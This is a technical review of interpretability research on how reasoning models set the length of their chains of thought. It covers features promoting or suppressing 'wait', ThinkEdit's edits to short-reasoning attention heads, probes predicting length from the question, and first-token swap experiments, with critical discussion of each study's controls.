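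$$A_k = f_k\,\big(v_k \cdot \nabla_x F\big)$$

where $F$ measures how strongly the model favours "wait", counting four spellings of the word. In the preprint, $F$ is their total probability, whereas the published version uses its logarithm. This affects which texts count most. If "wait" has probability $p$, a small increase in its logit changes $p$ at the rate $p(1-p)$ and $\log p$ at the rate $1-p$. At $p = 0.5$ these rates are 0.25 and 0.5, but at $p = 0.02$ they are about 0.02 and 0.98. The preprint's measure therefore gives most weight to positions where the model was undecided, and the published one to positions where "wait" was unlikely. Both versions report steering results for the same four features.

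Troitskii and colleagues kept the 50 features with the highest scores, which promote "wait", and the 50 with the lowest, which suppress it. Together these are 0.3 per cent of all features. The researchers chose that cutoff and don't report how much of the total effect the 100 features account for, so the small percentage doesn't show that the effect is concentrated in a few features.

They interpreted each feature by finding the texts that activated it most. The promoters mostly responded to "wait" and "But" in passages of backtracking. The suppressors were more varied: one responded to full stops at the end of the reasoning, another to final answers in mathematics, and others seemed to involve restarting. Many suppressors appeared to exist only in the reasoning model. That classification can be wrong, since *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes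 how a feature can look exclusive to the fine-tuned model when the base model represents the same thing with a different combination of features.

The ranking used only texts that lead up to a "wait", so the suppressors it lists were active but too weak to prevent the word. The list may miss features that usually prevent it, because they would be most active where the model writes something else.

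### What steering the features does

The researchers steered the model with all 100 features on one problem, finding three prime numbers that add up to 100. They started just before the first "wait" and tried ten strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,\frac{\lVert x \rVert}{\lVert v_k \rVert}\,v_k$$

The formula scales the added vector to $\alpha$ times the length of the activation, so these are large changes. If the two vectors are at right angles, the steered activation has a cosine similarity with the original of 0.89 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.55 at $\alpha = 1.5$.

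Adding suppressors considerably delayed the next "wait", as expected. Adding promoters also delayed it slightly, which Troitskii and colleagues attribute to excessive steering. Promoters could hardly have made "wait" appear sooner in this test, because it was already the next word in the original text. For the same reason, almost any strong disturbance might delay it, and the researchers did not steer with randomly chosen features for comparison. Subtracting promoters made "wait" disappear from the text, which is better evidence that they help produce the word.

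Four of the features produced distinctive text, and Troitskii and colleagues tested these on MATH-500. They took 100 problems on which the model had used "wait"; it had solved 81 of them. They steered with one feature at a time, at strength 1.5, and only for the first 100 tokens because steering throughout made the text worse.

| Feature | Role | Text on the prime-number problem | Correct on MATH-500 | Median change in length |
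|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Checks for other combinations | 81 of 100 | – |
| 744 | Suppressor | Returns to the initial approach | 81 of 100 | +39% |
| 188 | Suppressor | Repeats that it doesn't know | 84 of 100 | +28% |
| 25929 | Suppressor | Concludes and ends the chain of thought | 79 of 100 | +21% |
| 31748 | Promoter | Recalls unrelated facts and news | 61 of 100 | +45% |

These features affect more than the probability of one word. Reversing feature 25929, for example, made the model stop and generate a question about whether there was another possibility. But the labels describe behaviour on a single problem, and some of the text was barely coherent. With feature 188, the apparent doubt was an almost endless repetition of "I don't know". Features 188 and 744 both produced text beginning with "Wait" at strength 1.25, although both are supposed to suppress that word.

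On MATH-500, all four features made the responses longer, including the three suppressors, and even the one that had ended the chain of thought on the prime-number problem. Suppressing "wait" therefore doesn't necessarily shorten the reasoning. A model that has gone off course for 100 tokens may need several hundred more to recover, which would lengthen the response whatever the feature normally does.

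The drop from 81 to 61 per cent with feature 31748 is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences for the other three features are well within the expected variation. On the prime-number problem, steering with feature 31748 made the model drift into invented mathematics and the US government, so the drop doesn't show that promoting "wait" harms reasoning. Steering the same 100 problems with random vectors of equal norm would show how much of the damage, and of the extra output length, is specific to these features.

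## The length direction and the heads that write to it

When Troitskii and colleagues steered with features that suppress "wait", the model's responses got longer, so reasoning length must depend on more than that word. In *ThinkEdit*, Sun and colleagues looked for a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to reasoning length. They then searched for the attention heads that push the model towards short reasoning and edited those heads' weights.

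### A direction from long and short chains

Sun and colleagues collected responses to 2,000 problems from the GSM8K training set and kept those whose chain of thought was longer than 1,000 tokens or shorter than 100. At every layer $\ell$, they averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each response, then over the responses in each group, and subtracted the short group's mean from the long group's to get a vector $v_\ell$. They computed one vector after each layer's attention heads and another after its MLP.

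The long and short chains can come from different problems, so the direction may partly reflect difficulty. The chains also differ in style. In one example, the researchers steered a distilled Llama model towards short reasoning on a question about a dance class. Its chain of thought only listed the steps, and it did all the arithmetic in the final answer. Reasoning length doesn't count the final answer, so some of the apparent reduction is work that the model moved to after the end-of-thinking token.

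A short reasoning chain can go wrong in the same way without steering. On a problem about handshakes, the original model reaches 90 in its brief outline but gives 306 as its final answer, and the correct answer is 162. The direction may therefore separate outlining a problem from working through it, and differences in length may follow from that.

### What steering along it does

Sun and colleagues steered a model by adding $\alpha v_\ell$ at every layer, with $\alpha$ between −0.08 and 0.08. These values are small because the additions accumulate in the residual stream. With $\alpha = 0.08$, the additions over 32 layers total about two and a half times one layer's difference if the vectors point in similar directions.

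They tested distilled models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 200 GSM8K problems and on 140 problems from level 5 of MATH, its hardest level. A positive $\alpha$ lengthened the chains of thought and a negative one shortened them. On GSM8K, steering towards longer reasoning raised the 8B model's accuracy by about 10 points but lowered the 1.5B model's by about as much. On the MATH problems, shorter reasoning consistently reduced accuracy, while longer reasoning did not reliably raise it and often lowered it when the steering was strong.

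The researchers then steered along the direction in one layer at a time on GSM8K, with $\alpha = \pm 1$. Steering the middle layers changed length and accuracy the most. This shows where steering is most effective, which need not be where the model normally sets the length. Steering in the last layer has no later layers to act through, so many behaviours might respond more to steering in the middle.

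### Choosing heads and editing their weights

Each attention head adds its own vector to the residual stream, so researchers can measure separately how far each one pushes towards short reasoning. Sun and colleagues averaged the output of head $h$ over the short chains to get a vector $\bar c_h$, and projected it on the short-reasoning direction, which is the length direction reversed:

$$s_h = \bar c_h \cdot (-\hat v_\ell), \qquad \hat v_\ell = \frac{v_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell \rVert}$$

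Only a few heads scored highly, and most of these were in the middle layers. The researchers labelled the top-scoring heads "short reasoning" heads and changed the matrix $W_h$ through which each one writes its output:

$$W_h \leftarrow W_h\,\big(I - \hat v_\ell \hat v_\ell^{\top}\big)$$

This makes every output of the head orthogonal (at right angles) to the length direction and leaves the rest of the output intact.

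An invented residual stream with only two dimensions shows the calculation. Let the length direction be $\hat v = (0.6,\ 0.8)$, so the short-reasoning direction is $(-0.6,\ -0.8)$. Suppose that a head writes $(-2,\ -1)$ on average over the short chains. Its score is

$$s_h = (-2)(-0.6) + (-1)(-0.8) = 2$$

The edit subtracts 2 times the short-reasoning direction:

$$(-2,\ -1) - 2\,(-0.6,\ -0.8) = (-0.8,\ 0.6)$$

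The result has no component along $\hat v$, since $-0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0$. Suppose the same head writes $(1,\ 2)$ at another token, which pushes towards long reasoning by 2.2. The edit turns this into $(-0.32,\ 0.24)$ and removes that push as well. An edited head can no longer write along the length direction, whether towards shorter or longer reasoning.

The score has two weaknesses. It uses only the short chains, so a head that pushes towards short reasoning by the same amount in every text would also rank highly. Editing such a head would amount to adding a constant push towards longer reasoning. The score also grows with the size of a head's output, which can vary between layers. This probably doesn't explain the cluster in the middle layers, because if head outputs grow with depth, as Wang and colleagues' neuron scores did in Qwen3-4B, the bias would favour the last layers.

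### What the edit changes

The number of edited heads differs between versions of the paper. In the original preprint of March 2025, Sun and colleagues edited the top 2 per cent of heads, which changed 0.1 per cent of the model's parameters. They reported average accuracy gains of 2.43 points overall and 5.44 points among the 5 per cent of responses with the shortest chains. In the revised preprint of June 2025 and the version published that November, they edited about 4 per cent of heads and 0.2 per cent of parameters, and reported gains of 3.34 and 6.39 points. The parameter percentages include every number in the edited matrices, although the edit removes only one direction from each head's output, which has 4,096 dimensions in the 8B model.

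The table gives the results of the 4 per cent edit, averaged over ten runs. Each cell shows accuracy in per cent before and after the edit, then the change in average reasoning length.

| Benchmark | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.2 → 84.6; +47% | 82.3 → 89.4; +55% | 90.8 → 93.8; +52% |
| MMLU elementary mathematics | 68.5 → 90.7; +49% | 96.0 → 96.2; +2% | 95.1 → 96.6; +58% |
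| MATH level 1 (easiest) | 93.0 → 93.7; −6% | 93.5 → 94.4; +5% | 96.3 → 96.4; +4% |
| MATH level 5 (hardest) | 75.5 → 75.1; −13% | 85.5 → 86.5; 0% | 90.3 → 91.0; −1% |
| MATH-500 | 82.2 → 82.2; −10% | 87.3 → 88.1; 0% | 91.5 → 91.9; −1% |

The 15 accuracy changes average 2.9 points, less than the 3.34 in the published abstract. With either edit, about half of the overall gain comes from the 1.5B model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Sun and colleagues read the responses and found that the original model sometimes ignored the multiple-choice format and the edited model followed it more reliably, so that gain may have little to do with reasoning length. The GSM8K gains are more convincing because they appear in all three models and are several times the variation between runs.

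Sun and colleagues describe overall reasoning length as largely stable, with a net change of −0.27 per cent. They calculate this from the sum of the average lengths on all five benchmarks, so MATH level 5, with chains of over 4,000 tokens, counts far more than GSM8K, with chains of a few hundred. The edit lengthened the average chain on GSM8K by about half. On the harder problems, it barely changed the two larger models' chains and shortened the 1.5B model's. These heads therefore seem to affect whether a model answers an easy problem briefly or works through it, but they seem to have little effect on how long it works on a hard one.

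After the edit, the average length of the shortest 5 per cent of the 8B model's MATH-500 responses rose from 160 to 373 tokens, and their accuracy rose from 82.0 to 95.6 per cent. But the edit changes which responses are the shortest. If it lengthens the response to a question that the model previously answered briefly and incorrectly, that question may leave the group, which would raise the group's accuracy even if the model still gets the question wrong.

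Extra length alone doesn't explain the benefit. For comparison, the researchers appended "Wait" whenever a chain of thought had fewer than 500 tokens. This generally produced longer output than the 2 per cent edit, but only marginal gains in accuracy. The 1.5B model gained 5.4 points on GSM8K from the weight edit, even though steering it towards longer reasoning had lowered its score by about 10 points. Steering acts on every token, including in chains that are already long, whereas the edit removes only what particular heads would have written. The steering may also have been too strong for the smaller model.

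### Whether other heads would do as well

Sun and colleagues did not edit randomly chosen heads for comparison. Accuracy on GSM8K and MMLU kept improving as they edited 2, 4 and 8 per cent of heads, but this would also happen if editing almost any head helped. Random edits are perhaps more likely to do damage than to raise accuracy in three models. Yet in Onami and colleagues' experiments, silencing random neurons tripled one model's score on a law exam, and the gain on MMLU shows how much a change in answer format can contribute.

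Other studies show that heads can be misleading in this way. In a preliminary test, *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) removed a single located head from a 7-billion-parameter model and cut its GSM8K accuracy from 68.8 to 1.4 per cent. But removing one random early-layer head also lowered accuracy by 45.4 points, while removing either of two other random heads changed it by less than 2. The paper draws no causal conclusion and calls for testing 10 to 20 random heads from each range of layers. *ChainSearch* (2026) steered heads in a model trained on a synthetic reasoning task. Steering did not consistently improve the answers, whether the heads were chosen at random or by how well a direction separated correct from incorrect reasoning.

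*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) shows how to test selected heads more strictly. It compared five heads, selected from 144, with 1,000 random draws and 1,000 draws matched by layer. The selected heads had a clearly larger effect on new examples than either set. But when the study measured how much more they affected the target task than unrelated arithmetic, their advantage over random heads was weak, and it was weaker still in a larger rerun. Heads can therefore have a larger effect than random heads without being specific to the behaviour used to find them.

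For *ThinkEdit*, the equivalent control would remove the length direction from many random sets of heads in the same middle layers. A second control would remove a different direction from the selected heads, one along which they write equally strongly. A random direction would be too easy a comparison, because a head's output usually has almost no component along one in 4,096 dimensions.

### Later edits to length

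In 2026, the same group generalised the method. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use a steering direction to calculate a separate edit for every attention head and MLP neuron:

$$\Delta W = \lambda\,\hat v\,\hat k^{\top}, \qquad \hat k = \frac{W^{\top}\hat v}{\lVert W^{\top}\hat v\rVert}$$

Here $W$ is the component's output matrix, which multiplies the input from the left. The vector $\hat k$ makes the edit strongest on the inputs for which the component already writes most along $\hat v$, and $\lambda$ sets the edit's size and sign. With $\lambda = -\lVert W^{\top}\hat v\rVert$, the formula becomes the *ThinkEdit* edit, $-\hat v \hat v^{\top} W$. The new method can also partially weaken a component or strengthen it.

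It chooses $\lambda$ from the cosine $g$ between the direction and the component's average output, so a head no longer scores highly just because its output is large:

$$\lambda = \operatorname{sign}(g)\,\frac{\max(|g| - \tau,\ 0)}{\kappa}$$

The constants $\tau$ and $\kappa$ control how many components change and by how much. If $\tau = 0.3$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, a head with $g = 0.5$ gets $\lambda = 0.4$, one with $g = -0.35$ gets $\lambda = -0.1$, and one with $g = 0.2$ is unchanged. The method also measures the direction from the output of each layer's attention heads or MLP instead of from the whole residual stream. The stream at a middle layer includes the output of all earlier layers, so a direction taken from it may depend little on that layer's own heads.

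At equal accuracy, *Steer2Edit* shortened reasoning by 12.2 per cent more than the best steering method it was compared with. This suggests that adjusting components individually causes fewer side effects than steering the whole residual stream. The result doesn't show that only a few components control length, because the threshold $\tau$ leaves weakly aligned components unedited by design.

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) shortens reasoning by adding a direction to the activations of one layer, about 70 per cent of the way through the network, only at paragraph breaks. Vitenko trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to turn the description back into an activation. At 35 points in a single chain of thought where the next paragraph began with a word such as "Wait" or "But", Vitenko edited the part of the description that predicted what came next to say that the derivation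 would simply continue. The direction is the average change in the reconstructed activations.

In Qwen3-1.7B, adding the vector cut the number of generated tokens on GSM8K by 45.8 per cent and accuracy by 0.8 points. On MATH-500, the model used 31.3 per cent fewer tokens and lost about 3 points of accuracy. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points at every model size tested. The added vector was as large as the activation itself, and at this strength the model switched into Chinese in 37 per cent of its responses to hard problems. Still, a push at the moments when the model might start a check can remove much of the length without editing the middle layers.

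*S³* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) combined thinking and non-thinking versions of the same models by editing weight matrices throughout the network. Each edited matrix kept the non-thinking model's values along its most prominent directions and took the thinking model's values elsewhere. Across text, image and audio tasks, the combined models used 27.4 per cent fewer tokens on average than the thinking versions, and accuracy rose by 1 point. Researchers can therefore shorten reasoning without locating particular heads or neurons, so an edit's effect on length is weak evidence about where the model controls it.

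### Middle layers and last layers

The table compares interventions at different depths.

| Study | Layers | Intervention | Effect on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Mostly middle | Remove the length direction from 4% of heads | About half as long again on GSM8K; little change on hard problems in the larger models |
| Du and colleagues | 8–15 of 28 | Steer from concise to detailed | More reliable change than from similar groups of layers elsewhere |
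| Vitenko | About 70% of the way through | Steer at paragraph breaks | 46% fewer tokens on GSM8K |
| Zhao and colleagues | Mostly last few | Multiply the activations of selected neurons | Almost none unless "wait" is inserted |

These results are consistent with the middle layers setting a tendency towards brief or extended reasoning and the last layers turning it into tokens such as "Wait". If so, amplifying last-layer neurons would do little in a model whose middle layers did not favour extended reasoning. That may well have been true of the base models on which Zhao and colleagues tested this kind of amplification. Vitenko's intervention would act near the point where the tendency becomes a choice of word, at about the depth where "Wait" first appeared in Du and colleagues' logit-lens readings.

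The activity that Zhao and colleagues describe comes after "wait", too late to influence whether the model writes it, so different neurons may raise the score of "Wait".

The final layer's attention heads had the largest projections on Yan and colleagues' reflection direction. These heads might gather evidence for a check directly from earlier tokens instead of relaying a state from the middle layers.

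The length direction can extend beyond the middle layers of the network. *S³-CoT* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that activations for prompts requesting long and short reasoning begin to separate in the middle layers. In three of the four models studied, the separation lasts to the final layer. In the fourth, the distilled Qwen 7B, it is stable only in the middle layers, so studying that model alone would suggest that the direction is more confined to those layers than it is in the other three.

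The two sets of findings may also concern different behaviours. Sun and colleagues' edit mainly affects chains that would have been very short, while Zhao and colleagues selected neurons using chains of over 1,000 tokens that contained reflection. A single length setting would not explain why removing the short-reasoning direction shortened the 1.5B model's chains by 13 per cent on the hardest MATH problems.

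A direct test would combine both methods in one distilled model. Researchers could take a fixed piece of reasoning, edit the short-reasoning heads, and measure how the probabilities of "Wait" and the end-of-thinking token change at each line break. They would then restore the selected last-layer neurons to their activations from before the edit. If this returned the probabilities to their earlier values, the heads would be influencing the next token through those neurons, whereas no change would mean the influence reaches the output by another route.

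## Length set before reasoning begins and the decision to stop

Editing a model's weights, as in *ThinkEdit*, or steering its activations can change how long it reasons, but doesn't show how much of that length is set before it starts to write. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* that reasoning models plan the length of the chain of thought from the question alone and encode the plan as the size of a single vector.

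### Predicting length from the question

Sheng and colleagues used the MATH dataset, whose problems have difficulty levels from 1 to 5. They recorded the activation $x_q$ at the marker that opens the chain of thought, when the model has processed question $q$ but has not written anything. In each layer, they fitted a linear probe for the number of reasoning tokens $y_q$:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \sum_q (y_q - w \cdot x_q - b)^2 + \alpha \sum_j |w_j|$$

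The last term penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero, which limits overfitting. The researchers fitted the probe on nine-tenths of the problems and tested it on the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual lengths was above 0.8 in distilled Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the developers of Qwen. It was about 0.84 in the later layers of the distilled Llama 8B model, so the probe accounts for about 71 per cent of the variation in length there.

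They also averaged the activations at each difficulty level and subtracted the average for level 1:

$$r_i = \mu_i - \mu_1, \qquad i = 2, \dots, 5$$

In the distilled Qwen models, the four vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of around 0.99 in the best layer. They were longer for harder levels, roughly in proportion to the extra tokens the model used on those levels. Sheng and colleagues conclude that the model uses one direction for all difficulty levels and varies only how far the activation moves along it.

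The similarities are weaker evidence than they look because all four vectors start from the same point, the average activation for level 1. Suppose the averages for levels 1, 2 and 3 are (0, 0), (10, 0) and (10, 1). Then $r_2$ and $r_3$ have a cosine similarity of 0.995, even though the step from level 1 to level 2 is at right angles to the step from level 2 to level 3. Comparing successive steps would be a stricter test.

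Another of their checks was almost certain to come out positive. They applied the length probe to the difficulty vectors and found that it mostly predicted extra reasoning tokens. Apart from the constant $b$, this calculation gives the probe's average prediction for level $i$ minus its average prediction for level 1, so any probe that predicts longer reasoning on harder problems will pass.

### Difficulty or a plan

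A plan here is a quantity that the network computes in advance and later uses to determine how long it reasons. The probe could predict length even if the network had no such plan. Harder problems usually take more steps, so any activation that represents difficulty will also predict length. In the pencil example, the activation might represent that the problem needs one multiplication and one subtraction. The chain would then be short because two operations fill only a few lines, even if the network had stored nothing about length.

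Sheng and colleagues report correlations over all five difficulty levels together. It would be better to test whether the probe still works among problems of similar difficulty. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) balanced difficulty in this way for probes that predict whether an answer will be correct.

A second limit is that the same question can get responses of very different lengths. The length of response $j$ to question $q$ is

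$$L_{qj} = m_q + e_{qj}$$

where $m_q$ is the average for that question and $e_{qj}$ is the deviation of one response from it. A probe on the question can at best learn $m_q$. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, estimated how much this leaves out by drawing ten new responses to each GSM8K test problem from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table compares ways of predicting the length of a response.

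| Prediction based on | Average error (tokens) |
|---|---|
| The same number for every question | 58.7 |
| Prompt length and word statistics | 50.5 |
| Linear probe at the end of the prompt | 42.3 |
| Median of nine other responses to the same question | 34.8 |

Prompt length and word statistics, which require no access to the network, achieve half of the probe's improvement over a constant guess. The other half shows that the activations contain additional information about length, but that information could just be a better estimate of difficulty. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is an ordinary instruction-tuned model, so predictable length is not specific to reasoning models.

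Merzouk and colleagues trained another probe to predict, at every position in the response, how many tokens remained. If the prompt contained all the available information about length, the best estimate would fall by one with each token. In 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, the probe's average error was more than one token lower than that of such a countdown, and in five it was higher. Later activations therefore often contain information about length that the initial prediction lacks.

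The probe's estimate also jumps at "Wait". In Qwen3-4B's answers to GSM8K problems, it rose by 73 tokens on average at that word but fell by 0.7 at matched positions elsewhere. The model's expected length may change when it starts to reflect, or the probe may have learned to add a fixed amount at every "Wait" token. Merzouk and colleagues note that their comparison cannot separate these explanations.

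Reasoning models provide similar evidence. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) trained probes to identify which tenth of the chain of thought a token belongs to. Their best probes were right 30 to 36 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. On chains of more than 16,000 tokens, which were excluded from training, accuracy fell to between 13 and 25 per cent. They note that some of the accuracy may come from a token's position, since a token near the start of the text is probably in the first tenth whatever the model has planned. Giving the probe extra activations from the end of the question did not consistently help. If those activations held a plan, they should have helped, unless the model had already copied the plan forward.

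### Steering along the difficulty direction

To test for a causal effect, Sheng and colleagues averaged the four difficulty vectors and added $\lambda$ times the result to the residual stream at every layer and position. On mathematics problems, negative values of $\lambda$ shortened the chain of thought and positive values generally lengthened it, while the final answer stayed about the same length. Moderate positive values of $\lambda$ raised average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks by 0.5 to 2.4 points, depending on the model.

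The results on GPQA, the multiple-choice science test, are less regular. Each cell gives the average number of reasoning tokens, then accuracy.

| Model | $\lambda = -0.2$ | No steering | $\lambda = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 1,022; 5.7% | 6,998; 33.9% | 8,380; 40.3% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 886; 15.4% | 6,366; 50.8% | 5,137; 50.2% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 266; 17.4% | 5,881; 55.8% | 7,274; 54.3% |
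| QwQ-32B | 6,490; 48.4% | 8,088; 60.6% | 9,863; 55.9% |

Steering in either direction shortened the 14B model's reasoning, and the same happened on a code-writing test. With $\lambda = -0.2$, the three distilled models scored below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so they had probably stopped giving usable answers. At that strength, a shorter chain of thought is weak evidence that the direction controls length.

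Steering every position also doesn't test the central claim, that the model sets its reasoning length when it reads the question. If that claim is right, adding the vector only at the opening marker should be enough to lengthen the chain. If the model had to be steered throughout the response, that would suggest the direction influences each next token.

In the distilled 1.5B and 7B models, negative steering raised the logit of the end-of-thinking token and positive steering lowered it. The change was much larger than for randomly selected tokens or for the token that ends the whole response. To test whether changing this logit directly would have the same effect as steering, Sheng and colleagues multiplied it by a factor. Multiplying by 2 cut the 7B model's reasoning from 3,393 to 1,013 tokens, but the final answer grew from 386 to 5,795 tokens and accuracy fell from 92.2 to 56.2 per cent.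 Multiplying by 0.8 kept most models reasoning until near the 16,384-token limit and reduced accuracy to almost zero. The researchers infer that the change in the logit is a result of planning and not its cause.

Multiplying the logit is a poor test of this. Suppose the end-of-thinking token has a logit of 30 where the model would normally stop, and the next most likely token has 27. The odds are then about 20 to 1 in favour of stopping. Multiplying 30 by 0.8 gives 24, which makes the odds about 20 to 1 against. Adding 10 to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged, but multiplying by 0.8 would then lower the end-of-thinking logit by 8 instead of 6. A fairer test would add the same amount to the logit as steering does.

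The reported changes for reflection markers are tiny. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the logit of "Wait" rose by less than one ten-millionth, which has no practical effect on its probability. Du and colleagues found that steering made "Wait" more likely, but they measured this at positions where the model was about to write the word. The largest change Sheng and colleagues list is for "Alright", whose logit fell by 0.20 with $\lambda = -0.2$. These models often begin a chain of thought with "Alright".

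### Swapping the first token

The first word of a chain of thought has a large effect on its length. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied three distilled models, which open more than 90 per cent of their chains of thought on GSM8K with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First". Chains that open with "Okay" or "Alright" are much longer on average. The difference persists when the researchers force the model to start with each of the four words on the same question, so a tendency for harder questions to attract certain openings does not fully explain it.

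The first word might have its effect only by leading to different text. To test this, Liu and colleagues had the model write a chain that began with "Okay" or "Alright", then replaced that one token with "To" or "First" and left the next 199 tokens unchanged. They had the model continue from the edited text and, for comparison, from the original. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens after the first 200, then accuracy, both on GSM8K.

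| Model | Original first token | Replaced with "To" | Replaced with "First" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1,461; 88.6% | 419; 86.3% | 525; 86.9% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 1,019; 94.8% | 483; 93.7% | 347; 94.5% |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 1,348; 89.0% | 683; 86.6% | 666; 85.9% |

In one example, the 7B model works out how many goldfish a shop sold. After the original opening, it reaches the correct answer of 110 and rechecks it several times, taking 659 more tokens. After the swap, it gives the same answer in 224.

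The edited text can be slightly odd, as when "Okay, so I need to figure out" becomes "First, so I need to figure out", and the oddness alone might change the length. But the opposite swap made reasoning longer. Replacing "To" or "First" with "Okay" raised the 1.5B model's remaining length from 48 to 510 tokens on GSM8K and from 266 to 2,260 on MATH-500. This comparison covers only chains that had already reached 200 tokens, which on GSM8K came from 165 of the 500 questions. Oddness alone would be unlikely to shorten reasoning after one swap and lengthen it after the other. Swapping "Okay" for "Alright" would be a useful control, since it changes the text without changing the expected length.

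The effect is weaker on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where the swap to "To" or "First" shortened the remaining reasoning by 5 to 13 per cent.

Liu and colleagues then looked for the positions through which the first token exerts this influence. At each position $t$, they compared the next-token probabilities after "First", $p_t$, with those after "Okay", $q_t$, keeping all other text the same. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical measure built from the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

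$$J_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,a_t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,a_t), \qquad a_t = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_t + q_t)$$

The most sensitive tenth of positions accounted for 69 to 82 per cent of the total divergence. Some concentration is expected whichever token the researchers change, because most of the change will fall where the model has many options for the next token, such as at the start of a sentence. The model has little choice within an equation such as "60 − 17 = 43".

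The interventions are more informative. The researchers blocked all attention to the first token, in every head and layer, at positions where $J_t$ exceeded a threshold. On GSM8K and MATH-500, this closed 51 to 96 per cent of the gap in length between chains opening with "First" and chains opening with "Okay". It affected at most 23 per cent of positions, yet closed more of the gap than blocking attention at every third position. But on HumanEval, blocking at every third position closed more of the gap in two of the three models.

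Another experiment kept the first token and the attention unchanged, but at the sensitive positions the next token was drawn from the probabilities the model would have had after the other opening. Chains that opened with "First" became 3.7 to 7.9 times as long when the model used the "Okay" probabilities at these positions, and using the "First" probabilities in chains that opened with "Okay" cut their length by 53 to 90 per cent. The first token therefore seems to affect length by changing a limited number of later word choices, which it influences directly through attention.

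### What remains of a length fixed in advance

In these swaps, the changed token comes after both the question and the opening marker. A later token cannot affect earlier activations, so Sheng and colleagues' probe would make the same prediction for both versions. Yet the 1.5B model's remaining reasoning differed in length by a factor of more than three, so the activations at the opening marker do not encode a fixed length that the model then follows.

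The two results are compatible if the question sets the odds of different lengths. Suppose a model's responses average 1,500 tokens when they open with "Okay" and 500 when they open with "First". On a hard question, the model opens with "Okay" 90 per cent of the time, so its average is 1,400 tokens. On an easy question, it does so 30 per cent of the time, and the average is 800. A probe could predict both averages accurately from the question, even though individual responses might not be close to either. The length of a particular response would depend on which opening word the model sampled.

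Steering could work partly by changing the first token. Negative steering lowers the logit of "Alright", which suggests that it may favour openings that lead to shorter reasoning chains. Researchers could check this by forcing the same first token with and without steering and measuring how much of the effect on length remains.

### Heads that count down to a requested length

Language models can store a length in advance when the task requires one. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a set word count and final word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". The model, which is not a reasoning model, is almost always exact for lengths below 11 words, and its median error at 24 words is under four words.

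To find where the network keeps the requested length, researchers paired prompts that differed only in the number. In one example, the model has written nine words of a 15-word sentence. The researchers copied the activation at the token "-word" from the 10-word prompt into this run, one layer at a time. If "telescope", the word that would end the sentence at ten words, became likely as the next word, the copied activation was enough to make the model finish early. Copying worked from about layer 4 to layer 18 and had almost no effect after that, which implies that later tokens have retrieved the length from "-word" by layer 18.

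Only three attention heads in layer 18 passed a noticeable amount from "-word" to the tokens of the sentence. One is most active fairly early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third just before the end, and their combined output grows as the sentence approaches the requested length. Each head compares a vector for the current position with one for the target length, and for two of the three the match is closest when position and target are about equal. Dunefsky and colleagues selected the heads by output size. Ablating them would show whether the model needs them to stop at the requested length.

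The prompt does not have to state the target length. When a text contains several random strings of equal length, the model stores that length in its activations at each string's closing mark. Replacing those activations with ones from a text with shorter strings made the model predict an earlier end to the next string. Signs of the same mechanism also appeared near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells.

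Copying the activation moves the end of the text to a predictable place, which is much stronger evidence for a stored length than a correlation between question and length. The equivalent test for a reasoning model would be to copy the activation at the opening marker from a hard problem to an easy one and keep the first token the same. But all the countdown tasks have a definite target, whereas a chain of thought can end whenever the model reaches an answer, so a reasoning model may not need a countdown if it can detect that it has finished.

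### Activations near the final answer

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, report that activations enter a distinct region when a model is about to give its answer. They compared the base, instruction-tuned and R1-distilled versions of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K. The prompt told each model to begin its steps with "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on, and to put a special mark before the final answer. They recorded the activation at the token just before each label or mark and trained linear probes to tell these activations apart. The finding therefore applies to the final-answer mark, not the end-of-thinking token.

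A probe at the lowest layer identified the position before the answer mark with over 99 per cent accuracy in the distilled model, 93 per cent in the base model and 80 per cent in the instruction-tuned one. Sun, Dong and colleagues interpret this as a sign that reasoning training causes earlier movement towards a termination-related region. However, the lowest layer has done very little processing, so a probe there depends largely on which token is at that position. The distilled model may simply tend to write a different token before the answer mark than before a step label. The 80 per cent is also no better than a trivial baseline, since the instruction-tuned model averages 4.5 steps per solution and a probe that always predicted "not the end" would be right about 82 per cent of the time.

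Formatting is a less easy explanation for the results on solutions that the instruction-tuned model wrote without a required format. The researchers applied their probes to these solutions using natural breaks, such as paragraph ends. Probes at the best layer still identified the point before the answer with 92 per cent accuracy, whereas probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 59 per cent over all the categories.

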